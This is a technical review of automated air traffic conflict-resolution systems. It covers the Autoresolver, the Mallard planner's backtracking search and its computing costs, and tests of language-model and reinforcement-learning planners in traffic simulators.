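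*Automated Conflict Resolution* (Kupfer, Farley and colleagues, 2008) reports nine simulations of a later version of the program, covering the Cleveland, Fort Worth and New York centres at one, two and three times the traffic of a day in 2007. The program resolved all of the more than 27,000 conflicts without TSAFE. In an earlier study of Cleveland at double traffic, it had resolved 99.3 per cent and left 18 arrival conflicts to TSAFE. The new simulations avoided the worst of the arrival problem because Kupfer and colleagues limited growth in arrivals at the large airports to 50 per cent, even when they tripled the rest of the traffic.

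The perfect score measures how well the program searches. Every aircraft followed its predicted trajectory exactly, with no wind error or pilot response delay, so any plan that passed the check was bound to work. Prediction errors would probably lower the score, as they did in McNally and Thipphavong's simulations of a similar system.

Even with perfect forecasts, four aircraft in arrival conflicts at Fort Worth received between 15 and 19 resolutions each, though most aircraft that had to manoeuvre did so only once. Kupfer and colleagues blame the layout of the arrival fixes, which turned conflict resolution into a sequencing problem. The program can find a path that passes the check for one aircraft without producing a workable sequence for the whole stream, so repairing a plan for a whole sector takes a different kind of search.

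### When a person proposes and the machine tests

Controllers' what-if probes use the same test, but the controller proposes the resolutions. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes a 2012 NASA experiment in which controllers handled five simulated sectors. In one set-up, the controller drafted a new route or level on the display and immediately saw any conflicts it would cause. The controller could revise the draft as often as necessary before reading the clearance to the pilot by radio.

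In a more automated set-up, the controller could also ask the Autoresolver for a proposal and specify which aircraft should move or whether it should turn or change level. The proposal appeared as a draft like any other. The controller could edit it and then send it by data link if the aircraft was equipped for it, as half of the traffic was.

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) compared three ways of resolving conflicts: people using a what-if tool, people using both that tool and the Autoresolver, and the Autoresolver alone. The nine participants were four retired controllers, four pilots and a student preparing for controller training. They worked half-hour scenarios with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft in the airspace at a time. Their only task was to resolve the conflicts that the computer detected, and Homola told them to trust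 the detection completely.

The table gives the average number of losses of separation per run. "Manual" means the participant had the what-if tool but no proposals from the Autoresolver.

| Aircraft | Manual | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| About 60 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| About 90 | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

At 90 aircraft, the manual runs produced nearly one loss of separation a minute. One retired controller abandoned both manual runs at that level, so the averages for people cover the other eight participants. The what-if tool could still test any proposed resolution correctly, but participants could not come up with resolutions and test them fast enough for a scenario with more than 60 conflicts in half an hour.

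The difference between the interactive and automatic columns is too small to rank them. Each automatic average comes from only two runs, and the conditions differed. People could start resolving a conflict 12 minutes ahead, while the Autoresolver waited until 8 minutes ahead. This version of the program also tried turns before changes of level, could not change speeds and had no TSAFE as a backup. Homola points out that its losses of separation would be unacceptable in real operations.

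With 30 aircraft, controllers consulted the Autoresolver for 73 per cent of their resolutions and changed or rejected 9 per cent of its suggestions. With 90 aircraft, they consulted it for 96 per cent and changed or rejected 3 per cent, even though they rated its suggestions less acceptable (5.7 out of 7, compared with 6.6). They probably had no time to improve on suggestions they disliked. If so, a controller's approval adds least to the automated test when traffic is heaviest.

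### The domino effect parameter

Resolutions can remove conflicts as well as create them. In the Fort Worth simulation with triple traffic, 47 per cent of the arrival conflicts disappeared because of a resolution to some other conflict. To measure the net effect, researchers simulate the same traffic twice, once with conflict resolution and once without. The domino effect parameter is the relative change in the number of conflicts:

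DEP = (C_on − C_off) / C_off

C_on is the number of conflicts with resolution switched on, including those that were then resolved, and C_off is the number with it switched off. In the example, the only conflict with resolution off is between A and B. The permanent descent adds another between A and C, so the count rises from one to two and the parameter is 1. A value of zero means resolutions created as many conflicts as they removed, and a negative value means they removed more. The parameter can only be measured in simulation, because nobody can switch off resolution for real traffic.

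Sunil, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace*, studied aircraft that resolve their own conflicts without a controller. In their group's simulations, the parameter was negative and falling over a range of low traffic densities, but rose from negative to positive at extreme densities. They suggest that at moderate densities the manoeuvres spread the aircraft out, which prevents some later conflicts, and that at high densities there is too little room for this to help.

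Their model also shows how a chain of conflicts can grow without end. If each resolution creates half a new conflict on average, one original conflict leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two conflicts in total. If each creates 0.9, the total is ten. At one new conflict per resolution, the sum has no limit and the parameter tends to infinity.

Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, give an approximation in terms of traffic density:

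DEP ≈ ρ / (ρ_max − ρ)

Here ρ is the density and ρ_max is the density at which the chain reaction never ends. The parameter is 0.25 at a fifth of the maximum density, 1 at half and 9 at nine tenths. The formula cannot produce the negative values found in the simulations, so it is more useful for showing how steeply the problem grows than for predicting particular values.

The parameter also depends on the method of resolution. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated four methods in which aircraft resolve their own conflicts. All the aircraft cruised at the same level, so they could not avoid conflicts by climbing or descending. The parameter was highest for a method in which aircraft negotiate their manoeuvres, partly because long negotiations delayed the response. It was lowest for two methods, MVP and SSD, that make the smallest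 change of speed or heading needed to avoid a conflict. MVP calculates a change for each conflicting aircraft and adds the changes together, while SSD looks for a single velocity that avoids all of them at once.

SSD produced the fewest conflicts of the four methods but the most losses of separation. In dense traffic there was sometimes no velocity that avoided every other aircraft, and the aircraft then did nothing. MVP created more secondary conflicts than SSD but had far fewer losses of separation. Ribeiro suggests that the extra conflicts helped to scatter the traffic and make room for later resolutions. A low domino effect parameter therefore does not show that a method is safe. A forward check that rejects every plan with a secondary conflict may likewise leave the planner with no plan to issue. The Autoresolver's relaxed 5-minute test is one way to avoid this.

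### How far ahead to look

A longer look-ahead finds more secondary conflicts because the aircraft flies past more traffic. In the 2017 model, the area an aircraft searches for conflicts is 2 · D · V · t, where D is the horizontal minimum, V the speed and t the look-ahead time. With a 5 NM minimum and a speed of 8 NM a minute, this is 640 square NM for 8 minutes and 960 for 12. In evenly spread traffic, the longer test should find about 50% more conflicts.

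Looking further ahead also produces more false conflicts, because errors in the forecast have longer to grow. Suppose one aircraft is following another on the same route and will stay 9 NM behind it. The predictor overestimates the second aircraft's speed by 10 knots. After 8 minutes the predicted gap is 7.7 NM, which passes a test for 7 NM (the 5 NM minimum plus a 2 NM buffer). After 20 minutes the predicted gap is 5.7 NM, and the test rejects a good trajectory. Underestimating the speed could hide a real conflict, so looking further ahead does not guarantee finding it.

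A false conflict on a trial path usually only adds computing time and perhaps a longer detour. It becomes serious when few options remain and false conflicts rule out the last good one. A false conflict on an aircraft's current path is worse, because it can lead to an unnecessary clearance, and the resulting manoeuvre may create real conflicts.

This difference explains why the Autoresolver uses two time limits. It waits to resolve a conflict until 8 minutes before the predicted loss of separation, when Erzberger considers the forecast accurate enough to act on, but it checks the new path for conflicts over the next 12 minutes. If the forecasts hold and no other aircraft changes course, any remaining conflict on that path is more than 12 minutes away, so the program will not act on it for at least 4 minutes. For conflicts between aircraft heading for the same arrival fix, both limits can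 be as long as 20 minutes, because acting early makes it easier to find an efficient solution.

Some conflicts appear late however far ahead the probe searches. Mercer and colleagues analysed 1,076 conflicts that ended in a loss of separation or prompted action. Depending on the set-up, between 47 and 66 per cent first appeared more than 8 minutes ahead, and between 4 and 13 per cent first appeared 3 minutes or less ahead. The probe was already searching well beyond 3 minutes, so a longer look-ahead would probably not have revealed many of those late conflicts sooner.

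## Searching for a plan that is safe for every aircraft in the sector

The Autoresolver repairs one conflict at a time, usually by moving one aircraft. Agent Mallard, the planner that Kent and colleagues are developing, searches for a set of plans that keeps all the aircraft in a sector apart. It may change the plans of several aircraft before it accepts the set, and it can undo an early change that leads to trouble later.

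### Baseline plans on fixed lanes

Kent and colleagues designed Mallard for systemised airspace, where aircraft follow predefined GPS-guided routes instead of headings chosen by a controller. Each route has a centreline and two side lanes, 3.5 NM to the left and right of it.

The lanes reduce the number of options. Controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, so an aircraft in ordinary airspace can fly in 72 directions, at any of about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair. Replacing the 72 headings with three lanes leaves 60 combinations for one aircraft and 3,600 for a pair. The lanes also rule out some useful options, such as a 10-degree turn to pass behind another aircraft.

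Mallard first generates a baseline plan for each aircraft that is in the sector or expected to enter it within the next 15 minutes. Each plan has the aircraft climb to its preferred level, follow its route and start descending as late as it can while still reaching the level agreed with the next sector. The baseline plans ignore other traffic, so they will often conflict.

### Clearances that wait for a position

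Each plan is a chain of planned actions, each with a trigger, an instruction and a completion condition. The completion condition shows whether the aircraft has carried out the instruction. The trigger is usually a fact about where the aircraft are, such as "the two aircraft have passed each other", rather than a time.

Suppose aircraft A is flying east at 35,000 feet and has to descend to 33,000, while aircraft B is flying west along the same route at 34,000. They are 80 NM apart and closing at 16 NM a minute, so they should pass after 5 minutes. A timed plan might start A's descent after 5.5 minutes, when B should be 8 NM behind it. But if B enters the sector a minute late, it will be 8 NM further away than planned and the two will pass at 5.5 minutes, so A will start its descent with B directly underneath. If A instead waits until B has passed and is more than 5 NM away, it will start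 down about 20 seconds after they pass, whenever that happens.

Kent and colleagues write that such triggers make safety independent of exact timing. This is true for the two aircraft in the trigger, but if A descends later than expected, it may conflict with a third aircraft it would otherwise have avoided. Mallard therefore has to re-simulate the plan as traffic moves, and its planning cycle is meant to repeat every few seconds. If a trigger's condition is never met, the aircraft will miss its agreed exit level. The simulation treats that as unsafe, and Mallard makes a new plan.

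### The one-hour rollout and the loss-of-communication test

Mallard runs all the plans together in BluebirdDT for up to an hour ahead, five times as far as the Autoresolver's usual 12 minutes. This is long enough to follow most aircraft out of the sector. But the simulation leaves out any aircraft due to arrive more than 15 minutes from now, so a conflict-free result for the later part of the hour covers only some of the traffic that will be there.

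The design calls for several versions of each rollout. One uses the expected conditions, others vary the wind or delay the pilots' responses, and one simulates a loss of communication, with every aircraft continuing on its last clearance for 15 minutes without further instructions. If two aircraft would lose separation in the loss-of-communication version, Mallard treats them as in conflict, even if they stay separated under the expected conditions.

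This test can catch plans that depend on a later message. In the earlier example, where A climbs through B's level and B turns a few minutes later, the plan fails a silent rollout that begins after A's clearance and before B's turn. A silent rollout that begins now would miss the problem, because A does not yet have its clearance and stays safely at its old level. Kent and colleagues do not specify when in the hour the silent rollouts begin.

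### How the search repairs a plan

When the rollout contains conflicts, Mallard starts with the earliest one. Later conflicts may disappear once it has changed the earlier traffic, so work on them could be wasted. It classifies the conflict by the aircraft's vertical movements (four combinations), their relative direction (head-on, crossing or parallel) and their relative speed (similar, or one of the two faster). That gives 36 types, and each type has its own ranked list of strategies. The general library contains five named strategies, along with some variants:

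| Rank | Strategy | What the aircraft do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lateral separation | Two head-on aircraft each move to the lane on their own left, or each to the lane on their own right |
| 2 | Descent | One aircraft descends below the level of the conflict |
| 3 | Climb | One aircraft climbs above that level, if the lower one is unavailable |
| 4 | Exchange of levels | The aircraft move apart sideways, pass through each other's levels and rejoin their route |
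| 5 | Matched speed | Both aircraft fly at the same speed, one behind the other |

The ranking depends on the type of conflict. For example, when one aircraft is catching up with another, speed control or a temporary lane change ranks first.

Mallard then traces the conflict to the planned actions that cause it and replaces only those. If two aircraft meet head-on while cruising along the centreline, it replaces "follow the centreline" with a lane change in both plans and leaves their cruising levels and later descents unchanged. It then simulates the whole sector again, because the change may have affected other aircraft.

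In plain pseudocode, the algorithm is:

```
resolve(plan, depth):
    simulate all aircraft for the next hour
    if there are no conflicts: return plan
    if depth is 3: return "no plan"

    pick the earliest conflict
    list the strategies for its type, best first
    drop any strategy that reverses a change
        still in force on the same axis

    for each remaining strategy:
        replace the part of the plan that causes the conflict
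        result = resolve(changed plan, depth + 1)
        if result is a plan: return it
        undo the replacement

    return "no plan"

start:
    result = resolve(baseline plans, 0)
    if result is "no plan":
        send the two conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels
        alert the controller
```

The undo step makes this a backtracking search. If a lane change for the first conflict leaves a later conflict that no strategy can solve, Mallard cancels the lane change and tries a descent.

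The axis rule treats sideways and vertical movement separately. Once Mallard has moved an aircraft to the right, it may move the aircraft further right but not back to the left until the aircraft has passed the traffic that prompted the change. The aircraft can still climb or descend. The rule stops the search from moving an aircraft right to fix one conflict, then left to fix the next, which would recreate the first. It can also exclude a good solution that requires a move to the left, which the search can then reach only by backtracking to the original choice. The depth limit, not the axis rule, guarantees that the search stops.

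If the search finds nothing, the fallback immediately sends both conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels, regardless of fuel or the agreed exit levels, and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count every use of the fallback as a failure in their tests. The published algorithm ends with the fallback and runs no simulation after it. An aircraft may pass through occupied levels on its way to an unoccupied one, so this emergency manoeuvre needs a check as much as the others do.

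### How a lane change can cause another conflict

Suppose A is flying east along the centreline and B is flying west along it at the same level. Mallard's first strategy sends each aircraft to its own left. A moves 3.5 NM north and B moves 3.5 NM south, so they pass 7 NM apart.

A third aircraft, C, is also flying west on the centreline at that level, 15 NM behind B. Less than a minute after passing B, A passes within 3.5 NM of C. They are closing at 16 NM a minute, so they are within 5 NM of each other for about 27 seconds. Both side lanes are too close to the centreline for aircraft in them to safely pass centreline traffic at the same level.

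A and C were already in conflict before the lane change because they were flying towards each other, and the lane change did not remove the conflict. Mallard can fix it by sending C to its own left as well, behind B, but that uses a second resolution.

Kent and colleagues mention that a true secondary conflict can arise on a neighbouring route. Suppose a parallel route lies 7 NM to the north, and A will pass aircraft D, which is flying along that route's centreline at the same level. If A stays on its own centreline, the two pass 7 NM apart. If A moves to its northern lane to avoid B, they pass 3.5 NM apart.

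The simulation detects this, but the search may fix it with more changes than necessary. Mallard explores every plan that starts with the lane change before it tries a different first move. If the next strategy it tries is for A to descend 1,000 feet, the plan becomes safe and Mallard accepts it. A then changes both lane and level, although the descent alone would have avoided both B and D. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that the first safe plan may not be the one with the fewest changes. The advantage is that the search can stop as soon as it finds a safe plan.

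### What the RNAV 1 standard guarantees

The FAA's *Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)* explains that under RNAV 1, the navigation standard for these routes, aircraft should stay within 1 NM either side of their intended path for at least 95 per cent of the flight time. Kent and colleagues write that RNAV 1 guarantees 5 NM between aircraft in lanes 7 NM apart. Their calculation assumes that neither aircraft strays more than 1 NM towards the other, but the standard does not set 1 NM as a hard limit.

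The CAA's *Performance-based Navigation (PBN)* (2022), a guide to route spacing, gives the usual assumption behind that figure, which is that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.5 NM. Two aircraft in opposite lanes come within 5 NM if their errors towards each other add up to more than 2 NM. The standard deviation of the combined error is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71 NM, so 2 NM is 2.8 standard deviations. The aircraft would therefore come within 5 NM in about one passing in 430, which is far too often to guarantee separation.

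Real aircraft navigate much better than the standard requires. NATS analysed more than 35,000 departures from Heathrow and Gatwick and 5,903 flights at high level and high speed. According to the error distribution it fitted to straight sections, the chance of an aircraft being more than 2 NM off to one side is about one in a trillion. The CAA used these data to work out how far apart routes must be for ordinary navigation errors to cause less than one loss of separation per 100,000 hours of sector operation. Where the radar minimum is 5 NM, straight parallel routes must be 5.8 NM apart for traffic in the same direction and 6.2 NM apart for traffic in opposite directions, so Mallard's 7 NM is enough for both.

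Turns need more room. An aircraft normally begins a turn before it reaches the waypoint and cuts the corner, by an amount that depends on its speed and angle of bank. For two en-route routes that turn together, the CAA's minimum spacings are:

| Angle of turn | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25° | 6.3 NM | 6.6 NM |
| 25° to 35° | 8.5 NM | 9.0 NM |

On the map, Mallard's lanes stay 7 NM apart through turns, but that is too little for aircraft making the larger turns. The CAA's *Technical specifications and applications for performance based navigation* associates constant spacing through turns only with RNP, a related family of standards that also requires onboard equipment to monitor navigation accuracy and warn the crew. The 5 NM claim is therefore well supported for straight lanes and gentle turns. For sharper turns, Mallard would need wider lanes or aircraft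 that can fly turns of a fixed radius.

All these spacings assume normal navigation. They don't allow for a pilot following an instruction meant for another flight, a navigation system failing, or a crew turning to avoid a storm without telling the controller. DNV, the consultancy that reviewed the analysis for the CAA, examined departures from Stansted and judged that failures like these would probably cause most losses of separation.

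### What pilots do in a side lane when the radio fails

Mallard's loss-of-communication test assumes that a silent aircraft stays in its lane. British procedures may require something else. The CAA's *Radio Communication Failure Procedures* (2025) describes the rule as it stood in March 2025 for an aircraft that a controller has told to fly offset from its route without a specified limit. After a radio failure the pilot continues on the offset for 3 minutes, then returns to the planned route as directly as possible. (The CAA withdrew the notice in April 2026.)

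Suppose A and B move into opposite lanes 5 minutes before they are due to pass, and the controller's radio fails immediately afterwards. Three minutes later they are still 32 NM apart. If both pilots follow the rule and turn back at 30 degrees, they reach the centreline in a little under a minute. They are then head-on at the same level, about a minute from losing separation. The plan would still have passed Mallard's test, because the test simulates both aircraft staying in their lanes.

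The outcome depends on the legal status of the lanes. If the airspace authority publishes each lane as a route, and the aircraft's clearance follows that route to its end, the rule for offsets need not apply and the pilots can stay in their lanes. If a lane counts as an offset from the centreline, the simulation has to include the return after 3 minutes. Assuming that aircraft keep to the last lane for 15 minutes is cautious only if pilots would do so.

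### How long the search could take

Each call to the resolve function simulates the whole sector once. With five strategies per conflict and a depth limit of three, the worst case is one simulation of the baseline plans, five after the first change, 25 after the second and 125 after the third:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

Pepper and colleagues report that BluebirdDT runs at about 50 times real time for a single sector. At that speed, simulating one hour of traffic takes 72 seconds, and 156 such simulations take 3 hours and 7 minutes. Even the first simulation takes far longer than the few seconds intended for a planning cycle. An aircraft flying 8 NM a minute covers almost 10 NM before the first result arrives. After three hours, the aircraft in the original problem would have left the sector.

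The simplest scenarios run at up to 200 times real time, which reduces the worst case to about 47 minutes. Testing variations in wind and pilot response increases it again. Suppose Mallard tests each candidate with one normal hour, one hour with a different wind, one hour with delayed pilot responses and 15 silent minutes. Each candidate then takes 3.25 simulated hours, and the worst case at 50 times real time grows to about ten hours.

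Most searches should finish much sooner. If the first strategy works for each of three conflicts, Mallard needs only four simulations, which take just under five minutes without the variations. The axis rule removes some branches, and the search stops at the first safe plan. The program could also save time by recalculating only the aircraft whose plans have changed, or by simulating less than an hour ahead.

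Kent and colleagues suggest testing several strategies at once on different processor cores. This would speed up the 125 independent simulations at the deepest level. But each level depends on the results of the one before, so a search with three changes still needs four simulations in sequence. At 72 seconds each, they take nearly five minutes however many cores are available. A cycle of a few seconds would also require a much faster simulation, since BluebirdDT would have to run at 720 times real time to complete a single simulated hour in 5 seconds.

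These figures are estimates based on the digital twin's general speed, because Kent and colleagues have not published run times for Mallard, which may use a shorter or lighter simulation in practice. Pepper and colleagues cite their own work on faster predictors called surrogate models, which approximate a slower model. Using one in a planner would require evidence that it still detects the conflicts that matter.

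Limited computing time has already hampered another planner from the same project. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS describes an agent that failed the trainee controllers' exam. The team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exercise in real time. It responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blames a lack of processing power and considers the underlying method sound. Carvell and colleagues tested only two agents in those exams, Hawk and Falcon, so this agent was not Mallard.

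### Why four separate conflicts exceed the depth limit

The limit of three applies to all conflict resolutions since the baseline plans, not only to those in a chain of secondary conflicts. The accompanying text defines depth this way, and the published algorithm adds one to the depth every time it resolves a conflict, related or not.

Suppose the next hour contains four conflicts between four separate pairs of aircraft, each with an easy solution that affects no other aircraft. Mallard resolves the first three in turn, going one level deeper each time. The next simulation still contains the fourth conflict, but because the depth is now 3, the algorithm returns "no plan" without trying to resolve it.

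Mallard then backtracks and tries other strategies for the first three conflicts. These combinations all leave the fourth pair in conflict unless one resolution happens to remove two conflicts at once. Otherwise, if none of the strategies breaks the axis rule, the search runs all 156 simulations before using the fallback. An easy problem then takes as long as the hardest one the algorithm can face, and ends in an emergency manoeuvre.

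Four conflicts in an hour is a plausible number for a busy sector. Erzberger's simulation of recorded Cleveland traffic produced about 35 an hour across all the centre's sectors. Mallard's baseline plans may produce more, because they ignore other traffic.

Kent and colleagues say that they chose the limit during testing and that "in principle the depth can be as large as required". A higher limit solves the problem of the four pairs, but the worst case grows about fivefold with each extra level:

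| Depth limit | Most simulations | Time at 72 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 3.1 hours |
| 4 | 781 | 15.6 hours |
| 5 | 3,906 | 3.3 days |

With a limit of four, the easy example would need only five simulations if the first strategy worked for every pair. The longer times apply when many strategies fail.

A better remedy would be to handle unrelated conflicts separately. With five strategies for each of four independent pairs, the planner would need at most 20 trials, plus the baseline simulation and a final check of the whole sector. The depth limit could then apply only to chains of secondary conflicts, which it seems better suited to control. Separate handling would not help with a dense cluster, where the solution for one pair changes the options for the others.

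### Evidence that Mallard works

The published evidence is expert reviews and a few early tests. Kent and colleagues showed active British controllers and instructors how Mallard classifies conflicts and ranks its strategies, then took them through examples on the simulator. The controllers found that its logic broadly matched their own and that its manoeuvres were sound for the situations they saw. They also suggested several changes to the ranking and the details of the manoeuvres.

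These reviews are useful evidence that the strategies are sensible and that controllers can understand them, but they provide much less evidence about the search. A controller can judge whether a lane change suits two head-on aircraft, but cannot easily tell whether the program will still find a plan after that change has affected three other flights.

Kent and colleagues tested Mallard in BluebirdDT on a small subset of the trainee controllers' exercises, with isolated conflicts in simple arrangements. It detected conflicts and resolved some without causing new ones in the simulation. They do not report how many exercises they ran, how often Mallard succeeded, how long it took or how often it used the fallback. The tests show that the parts can work together, but not how the search copes with several conflicts at once.

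Kent and colleagues plan to run the full set of exercises, measure safety and computing time, and compare Mallard's solutions with those of human controllers. Carvell and colleagues intend to put Mallard through the formal exam when it is mature. Later publications do not appear to contain results from either evaluation. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports two awards for the wider project but no test results for Mallard.

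The project also planned a trial with live traffic data for 2026. Karp and Iannotta described it in the magazine Aerospace America before Easter 2025. An AI agent would receive the same information as the controllers on duty but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft, and the researchers would compare its decisions with the controllers'. The researchers had not yet chosen an agent. A trial like this could show how many conflicts Mallard faces in a real hour of traffic, how deep its searches go and whether it finishes them in time.

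## Language models and reinforcement learning as planners

The Autoresolver and Mallard choose from manoeuvres that people wrote down in advance. Training, rather than such a list, shapes how a learned planner responds to traffic, and its developers find out what it does largely by running it.

In reinforcement learning, a program controls simulated traffic through thousands of practice runs, called episodes, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training makes actions that earn high rewards more likely and produces a policy, a function that takes the current traffic situation and returns an action such as a 10-degree left turn. A large language model learns to predict text. Given a written description of the traffic, it can write a plan, a clearance or a command for a simulator.

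### Why a learned plan needs an outside check

Mallard sends two head-on aircraft into opposite lanes because the lanes are 7 NM apart. A turn chosen by a reinforcement learning policy has no comparable explanation. The policy chooses the action that did best in training, and current traffic may differ from the training traffic in ways that affect whether the turn works.

A language model gives reasons for its plan, but they can be false. In 2024 experiments at Delft University of Technology, described by Andriuškevičius and Sun in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, a Llama 3 model planned to send one aircraft to 15,500 feet and another to 16,000 feet. The plan described the resulting gap of 500 feet as "more than the required 2,000 ft". A forward check simulates the two commands from the aircraft's actual positions, without using the explanation. If the aircraft come within 5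 NM of each other, the check finds that their vertical separation is half the minimum and rejects the plan.

False information can also build up over a conversation. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine language models play the controller in radio exchanges from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. In one run, a model working from its own earlier replies had begun answering "Roger" by the 24th exchange and failed to hand the pilot over to the next controller. When the researchers replaced those earlier replies with the real controller's, the model gave the right facility and frequency. Across the experiment, the models reproduced the form of controllers' speech more reliably than its operational content.

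Developers can combine a learned planner with a simulator in three ways:

- Optional simulation: the model can call a simulator, but it can also issue a clearance without doing so.
- Enforced simulation: a separate program simulates every proposal and blocks any that fails. Kent and colleagues designed the rule-based Mallard this way.
- Training-only simulation: the planner practises in a simulator, and afterwards its actions take effect without a test.

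Only enforced simulation ensures that every clearance has passed a forward check.

### When the model decides whether to simulate

In the Delft experiments, Andriuškevičius and Sun connected GPT-4o and Llama 3 to BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator that stood in for the real airspace. The model could list the aircraft, retrieve predicted conflicts, monitor the traffic for a chosen time or send a command, in any order. It could not try a command on a copy of the traffic first. Each command took effect at once, and the model could only check afterwards whether a conflict remained. The model also determined when the loop ended, so it could stop too early if it wrongly classified the traffic as safe.

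All 120 test scenarios would have ended in a collision without intervention. There were 40 each with two, three and four aircraft. In some set-ups one model did everything, and in others three copies acted as planner, executor and verifier. Some set-ups also had a library of notes on past solutions.

| Set-up | Resolved | Loss of separation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 112 | 4 | 4 |
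| GPT-4o, one agent with library | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, three agents, with or without library | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3, one agent | 62 | 45 | 13 |
| Llama 3, one agent with library | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3, three agents, with or without library | 115 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4o resolved every scenario with two or three aircraft. All eight failures of the single agent without the library therefore came from the 40 scenarios with four aircraft, of which it resolved 80 per cent. The best result, 119 out of 120, is hard to interpret because the library held 110 notes out of a possible 120, which suggests that they came from the test scenarios themselves. If so, the model could often look up a solution to the conflict it was facing.

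In some failures, the system solved one conflict but created another. In one case, the planner told an aircraft to change level by 4,000 feet. The verifier acted too soon and sent two aircraft climbing towards each other. Llama 3 also introduced new conflicts by copying manoeuvres from the library that did not suit the current traffic.

Other failures occurred when the executor turned the plan into commands. It sometimes ignored instructions to maintain a level, and it once skipped an instruction that contained no number. A check on the written plan would miss these errors, so the check has to run on the commands the system is about to send.

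The researchers then improved the prompts and reran the failed scenarios, and GPT-4o working as a single agent resolved all of them. They don't report rerunning the scenarios it had already solved, so the new prompts might have caused failures there. Both models are now far behind the best available. A better model would fail less often, but with this design each command would still take effect before being tested.

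Access to an accurate simulator does not necessarily help a model when using it is optional. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment in which to test actions before taking them. The tasks were puzzle games, navigation and robot manipulation. With the simulator available, average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-4o fell from 40 to 36 per cent. GPT-5 rose from 47 to 48 per cent, but used the simulator in only 21 per cent of cases. The models often simulated a single favoured guess instead of comparing alternatives.

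Results were even worse when the researchers instructed the models to simulate before acting. But the models interpreted the simulations themselves and chose what to do next, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of enforced simulation, which takes that choice away from the model.

### When simulation ends with training

A training reward can include a forecast of separation, but it cannot block an action once the policy is in use. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained policies in BluebirdDT to steer two aircraft at the same level. When the aircraft are less than 150 NM apart, the safety reward is:

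r = (d/150 − 1) · exp(−(s/5)²)

Here d is the present distance between the aircraft and s is the smallest distance the simulator predicts, both in nautical miles. For aircraft now 50 NM apart, the reward is −0.67 if they are on course to meet, −0.25 if they will pass 5 NM apart and −0.01 if they will pass 10 NM apart. Passing at 4.9 NM instead of 5.1 NM lowers the reward by only 0.02, although only the first is a loss of separation. Training also balances this reward against others for staying near the route and issuing few instructions, so a policy may allow some risk in order to score higher on those.

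In 100 test episodes, aircraft lost separation once under a policy that built up turns from 10-degree steps and nine times under one that chose directly among turns of up to 90 degrees. The first policy issued an average of 81 instructions per half-hour episode to two aircraft, or one every 22 seconds. That is about 40 per aircraft, above the researchers' target of fewer than 30.

*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) uses a trained policy, which can respond almost immediately, to avoid the computation needed to simulate forward during operation. Each aircraft in the paper's BlueSky simulations runs the same policy and chooses its own speed changes. The policy includes an attention network that learns how much weight to give each of the other aircraft, so it can handle any number of them without assuming that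 the nearest is the most dangerous.

*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as its policy. The model starts from random noise and refines it in steps into scores for 27 combinations of heading, speed and level changes. The method is meant to keep several good manoeuvres available, such as a turn and a descent, whereas ordinary policies tend to settle on one. However, the policy's input covers only the three nearest aircraft. If three aircraft were flying away at a distance of 15 NM, the input would leave out a fourth that was 20 NM ahead and closing at 16 NM a minute, less than a minute from a loss of separation.

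In the densest traffic, with about 36 other aircraft, the method succeeded in 94.1 per cent of episodes and had about 59 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than the next best method. A near mid-air collision here means coming within 200 metres of another aircraft at the same level. An episode counts as a success if the aircraft reaches its destination without one, even if it lost separation on the way. The method filters out only actions that the aircraft cannot fly or that break fixed rules, and the filter does not take other traffic into account.

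The simulation moves in steps of about 30 seconds. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 800 km/h each get 13 km closer to each other. If the program measures distances only at those steps, it would miss about 97 per cent of direct head-on passes. The comparison with other methods may still hold, since all of them were tested in the same simulation, but the true number of near collisions could be much higher.

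*Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (Xue, Verma and colleagues) describes a 2026 NASA project in which one language model chooses manoeuvres and others translate controllers' phrases into BlueSky commands. The model that chooses manoeuvres is GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. It steered one aircraft to a waypoint past five others at the same level. A simple program projected the aircraft's path up to ten minutes ahead and called the model only when it found a conflict, but nothing tested the turn the model then chose.

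Over 1,000 episodes, fine-tuning raised GPT-2's success rate from 65.9 to 94.8 per cent. A plain neural network with about 12,000 adjustable values succeeded in 64.3 per cent of episodes before training, when it turned more or less at random, and in 96.1 per cent after training. Nearly two thirds of the episodes therefore required little skill. The fine-tuned language model still failed in about one episode in 19.

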